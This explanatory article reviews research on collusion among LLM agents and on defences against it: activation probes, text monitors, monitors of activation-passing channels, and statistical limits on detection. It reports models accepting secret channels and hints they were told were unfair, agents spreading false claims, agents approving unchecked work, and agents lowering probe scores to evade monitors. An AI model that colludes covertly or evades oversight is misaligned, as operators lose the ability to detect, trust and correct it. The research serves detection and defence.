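In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two competitive games a private channel or a set of secret hints, and told them that using either would be unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the wording was neutral, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and Claude accepted it every time.

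Claude also refused tools that were available to every player, so its refusals were not a reliable sign of fairness. Some models behaved differently without an instruction to maximise points. GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of always, although it still always accepted the channel.

Nakamura and colleagues kept Colosseum's wording neutral, with no mention of secrecy or unfairness, to avoid provoking collusion. These results suggest that this may also have removed a warning that would have led some models to hold back. Offering agents a private channel, however the offer is worded, also cannot show how often they would look for one that nobody had given them. OpenAI's agents built their own in a package store. A test for that tendency would have to leave a similar opportunity in place without pointing it out.

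### The countermeasures they tried

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a model monitored the private channel in Jira and reported any coalition plans on the public one. The monitor and the agents all ran GPT-5.4 mini, and the agents were instructed to collude. In 40 pairs of runs, the average coalition advantage was 3.80 without the monitor and 0.42 with it. The confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.71 to 6.06, but the monitor very probably helped.

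The monitor was instructed to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, harmful or not, so it would probably also flag the two agents that wanted to avoid duplicate poster jobs. An operator would need to find out how often it interrupts useful cooperation. The monitor also can only read channels that the operator knows about.

The second defence targeted the false claims about absent colleagues. When all the agents could see a reliable record of the victim's schedule, the share that believed the lie fell from 8 in 40 to none. The dishonest agents sent about as many messages as before, so the record probably caused the drop. Many claims in real work, such as an agent's statement that a task is too hard for it, have no such record to check against.

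The researchers also recommend tighter access controls or independent checks for agents in powerful positions, and networks that let agents verify what others tell them. They did not test either measure as a defence, but the first follows closely from the Hospital results, where coalitions that included the provisioner benefited most and were least visible in the group's score.

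## Detecting collusion from the models' internal activity

A monitor that reads agents' messages can miss an unfamiliar code or an unknown channel. An operator that runs the models itself can also examine their activations, the numbers computed inside each model as it processes its input. If an agent is following a secret agreement, its activations may differ from those of an honest agent even when its messages look ordinary.

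### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect examples of agents that are colluding and agents that are not, and record the activations at a fixed point in each agent's text. A program then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its activations:

score = weight₁ × activation₁ + weight₂ × activation₂ + …

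Suppose a model had only two activations, and the probe's weights were 0.8 and 0.6. An agent with activations of 2 and 1 would score 2.2, and one with activations of −1 and 0.5 would score −0.5. The open model Qwen3 32B has 5,120 activations at each stage of its processing. With so many activations, a probe can easily learn to detect something that merely accompanied collusion in the training examples.

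Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. If three collusive cases score 9, 7 and 4 and three innocent cases score 6, 3 and 2, the collusive case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

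An operator also has to choose a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss collusion at that threshold. Suppose 2% of innocent cases score higher than every collusive case, and the other 98% score lower than any collusive case. The AUROC is 0.98, but if the operator tolerates false alarms in only 1% of innocent cases, the threshold has to be so high that the monitor catches no collusion.

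### Committees, sabotage and blackjack

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, first published in April 2026, introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for testing probes on groups of agents. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, trained their probes on simulated committees, then tested them on other kinds of work.

Each committee has four agents and chooses between two options. In one of the 50 scenarios, a hospital committee decides which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusion runs, two members learn that a major donor favours the patient with the worse prognosis. They agree in private to argue for that patient on medical grounds, then join the public discussion. All four members are honest in the control runs.

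The first set of unfamiliar scenarios contains six kinds of workplace task, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting, in which two agents work together to slip a flaw or a bias past their colleagues. The second is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more, in a code the two invent before each game.

The probe scores each agent separately, so the researchers tried five ways to judge the whole group. *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score in the group. *Deception Split* subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1, the peak is 2.0 and the split is 1.9. If they score 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the peak is still 2.0 but the split drops to 1.1, because only one agent stands out. Deception Split therefore suits groups with two colluders,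 but the operator has to know that there are two.

The *Asymmetry Probe* combines the split with the average, range and variance of the four scores. *Sorted Concatenation* trains a classifier for whole groups on the agents' full activations, ordered from the most to the least suspicious agent. *Activation Alignment* measures how similar the agents' activations are, since sending or interpreting a hidden signal might change how an agent processes the shared conversation. It doesn't use the probe's scores.

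The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

| Model | Committees | Workplace tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method for each model scored at least 0.99 on blackjack, but that method varied between models. Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS but only 0.76 on DeepSeek, while Sorted Concatenation scored 1.00 on DeepSeek and 0.77 on GPT-OSS. An operator would have to choose a method before knowing which one works, so the 0.99 is too optimistic. The workplace results also got worse in larger groups. Deception Split scored 0.88 with four Qwen agents and between 0.56 and 0.68 with eight, depending on the number of colluders.

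In a test with Llama on workplace tasks, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would already put the rate at 2.8%.

The blackjack game is the best argument for looking inside the models. A Qwen model that read the table talk caught 1 of the 20 colluding pairs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not. Carissa Cullen, one of the project's leaders, reports this 100% false positive rate in Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* When the researchers gave Claude examples of card counting, it caught all 20 pairs without a false alarm. With examples of the committee collusion that the probes had trained on, it caught 11, again without a false alarm. The table talk therefore contained enough information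 for a capable monitor to detect the collusion once it had examples of card counting. The probes' advantage was that they needed no such examples.

### Whether the probe detects the decision or the instruction

In NARCBench, all the colluding agents had been instructed to collude, and none of the honest agents had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. The researchers had discarded the 14 committee runs in which instructed agents failed to collude, so a probe could not learn the difference from the training data.

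The researchers checked for accidental differences by training a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and the probe failed, as it should have. But neither half had received the instruction, so this check could not show whether the main probe depended on the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, ran a previously missing test of whether a probe can tell agents that collude from agents that refuse. They reused NARCBench's committee scenarios and gave some agents the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along. A probe trained on this new data with the Oxford team's method had an AUROC of 0.46 for separating colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 6% of attempts to collude before the committee voted.

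Adding refusers and honest coordinators to the innocent training examples produced a probe that separated colluders from refusers perfectly and caught 86% of attempts. But when Mohsin and Rahman recomputed the activations with the instruction and private messages removed from the text, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with two other models and with a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The shortened text was unlike anything in the probe's training, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the probe flagged 59% of the groups whose members had received the instruction but not acted on it, so it was clearly responding to more than the agents' decisions.

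To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers gave a new set of agents identical prompts that described the scheme and let them choose whether to join. Some joined and others refused. A probe trained on these choices could not use the instruction to tell the agents apart. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was gone, so the activations contain some information about the decision. However, the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its worst false alarms were agents that had coordinated honestly in private.

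A probe that mostly detects instructions can still be useful, because an attacker may have hidden an instruction where the operator isn't looking, or the agent may have acquired the goal in training. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second possibility by training a collusive goal into some copies of a model and giving every agent an honest prompt. Their instruction-sensitive probe separated these copies from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold they had set earlier, it flagged every colluding group but also 21% of the groups with honestly trained copies. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

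Mohsin and Rahman also found that testing a monitor after the vote can inflate its score. A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. An operator that wants to prevent the outcome needs to know how a monitor performs before the vote. Reading the public discussion before the vote would often not help either, because in 57% of attempts none of the colluders had yet argued openly for their option.

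### Collusion that nobody asked for

The Oxford researchers later tested their probes on agents that had not been told to collude. In one environment, two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the system limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough of its work for the other to check properly. Sometimes an agent accepts the work anyway.

The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' justifications and later reflections for mentions of the coordination and found them in only 2 of the 229. A monitor that detects collusion only when agents state their plan would have missed nearly all of these rounds.

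The probes did little better. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe all scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. Activation Alignment reached 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73. These two methods use the agents' full activations, not just the probe's scores, so the activations may contain some sign of the behaviour that the probe did not learn from instructed colluders.

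The agents may also have had no plan to put into words. The researchers' definition of collusion requires at least two agents, but they counted a round as collusive if at least one agent had colluded. An agent that accepts work it could not check may be careless or eager to finish, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged badly. The figure of 2 in 229 is therefore strong evidence that agents can approve each other's work improperly without explaining why, but weaker evidence that they were secretly working together.

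Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on published records of emergent collusion and got an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because the agents in those records had discussed the collusion openly. Agents evidently discuss emergent collusion openly in some settings but not in others, so neither probes nor text monitors are safe to rely on alone.

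The Oxford researchers also simulated a simplified version of the July 2026 message board, where an agent could find a request for help and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The five methods scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but four cases are far too few to judge them. The probe was also trained on Qwen's activations, while the agents ran on GPT-OSS 120B, whose activations need not correspond to Qwen's. It is still unknown whether a probe would have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

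### Why most alarms would be false

Collusion is probably rare in ordinary use, so even a good monitor is hard to rely on. Suppose 10 of an operator's 100,000 episodes are collusive. A monitor that catches 90% of the collusive episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would flag about 9 collusive episodes and 1,000 innocent ones.

| | Collusive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
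| Alarms | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real, or fewer than 1 in 100. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only 9 honest episodes, about one in 11,000. To be reasonably confident of such a low rate, researchers would need to test the monitor on roughly 33,000 honest episodes with no false alarms, and Mohsin and Rahman's largest test had 3,894.

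A second check with the same error rates can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. It would leave about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones. In practice, both checks may be wrong about the same episodes. The probe trained on choices had the most trouble with agents that coordinate honestly in private, and those agents would also trigger a text monitor that, like Colosseum's, flags any private agreement.

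The Oxford researchers also describe a method for combining evidence from many rounds. The operator starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it each round by a number that is larger the more strongly that round points to collusion. If this number averages no more than 1 for honest groups, an honest group's value has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the operator watches. If the number were 3 in every round, the value would pass 100 in the fifth round. The researchers have not yet tested this method on agents.

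A threshold set on one task may also be wrong for another. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between the committee and code-review tasks, it still ranked groups well, but a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4%, the operator in the example would face about 4,000 false alarms. Resetting the threshold requires only episodes from the new task, which are easy to collect, but they must really be honest.

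Agents that know about the monitor can also lower their scores. In another test, Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was examining their internal state, and the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the scores had simply shifted downwards, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained against the probe might be much harder to catch.

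### Agents that exchange internal states

Agents can communicate without text. One model can pass some of its activations directly to another, which processes them along with its own prompt. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of this kind that ran three to seven times as fast as agents that write to each other. Developers therefore have a good reason to use such channels, but a transcript would not contain what the agents told each other.

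Kaur and colleagues propose a monitor that learns what harmless messages of this kind look like, so it doesn't need examples of every possible attack. It has three layers:

1. The first measures how unusual a message is. It compares each number in the message with the average for harmless messages in the same context.
2. The second measures whether the message changed the receiver's action. It compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible action with and without the message.
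3. The third breaks the message down into at most 16 features that a small network learned from harmless messages. A message scores high if the network cannot reconstruct it well or if its features are rare.

A message has to score higher than 95% of harmless messages in one layer before the next layer counts. This makes sense because an unusual message can be harmless.

The researchers tested the monitor in auctions where some bidders secretly kept their bids low. The second layer's score was

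(fall in the expected bid) + 5 × (relative entropy)

where relative entropy measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and a rise in the expected bid counts as zero. Suppose a bidder would normally be equally likely to bid 100 or 120, but after receiving a message it bids 100 with a probability of 90%. Its expected bid falls from 110 to 102, and the relative entropy is about 0.37, so the score is 8 + 5 × 0.37, or roughly 9.8.

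The monitor's average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran the same model and 0.854 when they ran different ones. For mixed pairs, the researchers first had to learn a translation between the two models' activations. When they combined the three scores without requiring a message to pass one layer before the next, the averages fell to 0.824 for same-model pairs and 0.643 for mixed pairs.

These figures come from an easier test than discovering an unknown secret channel. In some of the collusive cases, the agents stated their plan in public text. In the others, the researchers had designed the private signal to lower bids, told the receiver that a private message was coming and asked it to infer the strategic intent. The agents therefore did not have to invent a code or notice that one existed.

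The second layer also depends on knowing what the receiver would have done without the message. In auctions with up to 100 bidders, this layer alone separated the cases perfectly, so comparing the receiver's decisions with and without the message seems to explain most of the method's accuracy. An operator that hosts the receiving model could make this comparison by running the decision again with the message blocked. That is practical for a single bid, but much harder for an agent that has already spent hours changing files and contacting other systems.

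### Who can look inside the models

Companies that develop their own models and anyone who runs an open model can use these methods. Outside evaluators can too if a developer gives them access. A business that rents a model usually cannot, although the provider could run probes on its behalf. In July 2026, OpenAI had the necessary access to all the agents on the message board because it was running them itself.

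In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's production monitors already build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. This text could reveal a plan that nobody had thought to train a probe to detect, but only if the translation is accurate. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

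Nobody has this access to all the agents when they belong to different organisations. If suppliers' agents bid for contracts on a shared platform, for example, the platform cannot inspect the suppliers' models. An AI company whose models are used by several suppliers could inspect those models, but it would also need to know which agents were dealing with one another.

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation that uses only the agents' behaviour. It would measure whether an agent's output helps predict outcomes such as who wins a contract, and whether that link disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It would also look for unusual wording, timing and tool use. The detector would combine these measures into one score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set on honest episodes.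 Ghanem plans to report the share of collusion caught at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% while the colluders keep adapting to the detector. The scores in the paper are placeholders for an experiment he has not yet run, so there is no evidence of how well the detector works.

The paper does establish a limit on what any such detector can achieve:

share caught ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2)

The relative entropy ε measures how much collusive behaviour differs from honest behaviour, as far as the monitor can observe it. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(ε/2). If colluders keep ε down to 0.005, that margin is 0.05, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of cases. If the monitor sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to about 3.5%.

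The limit is higher for a monitor that can watch the same agents for longer. Over 100 independent decisions, an ε of 0.005 per decision adds up to 0.5, which raises the limit to 51%. A real detector might still catch far fewer cases, and combining the evidence requires knowing which records belong to the same agents. Ghanem suggests linking records through stable agent identifiers. He also suggests that cooperating organisations could give an auditor limited access to their models' activations.
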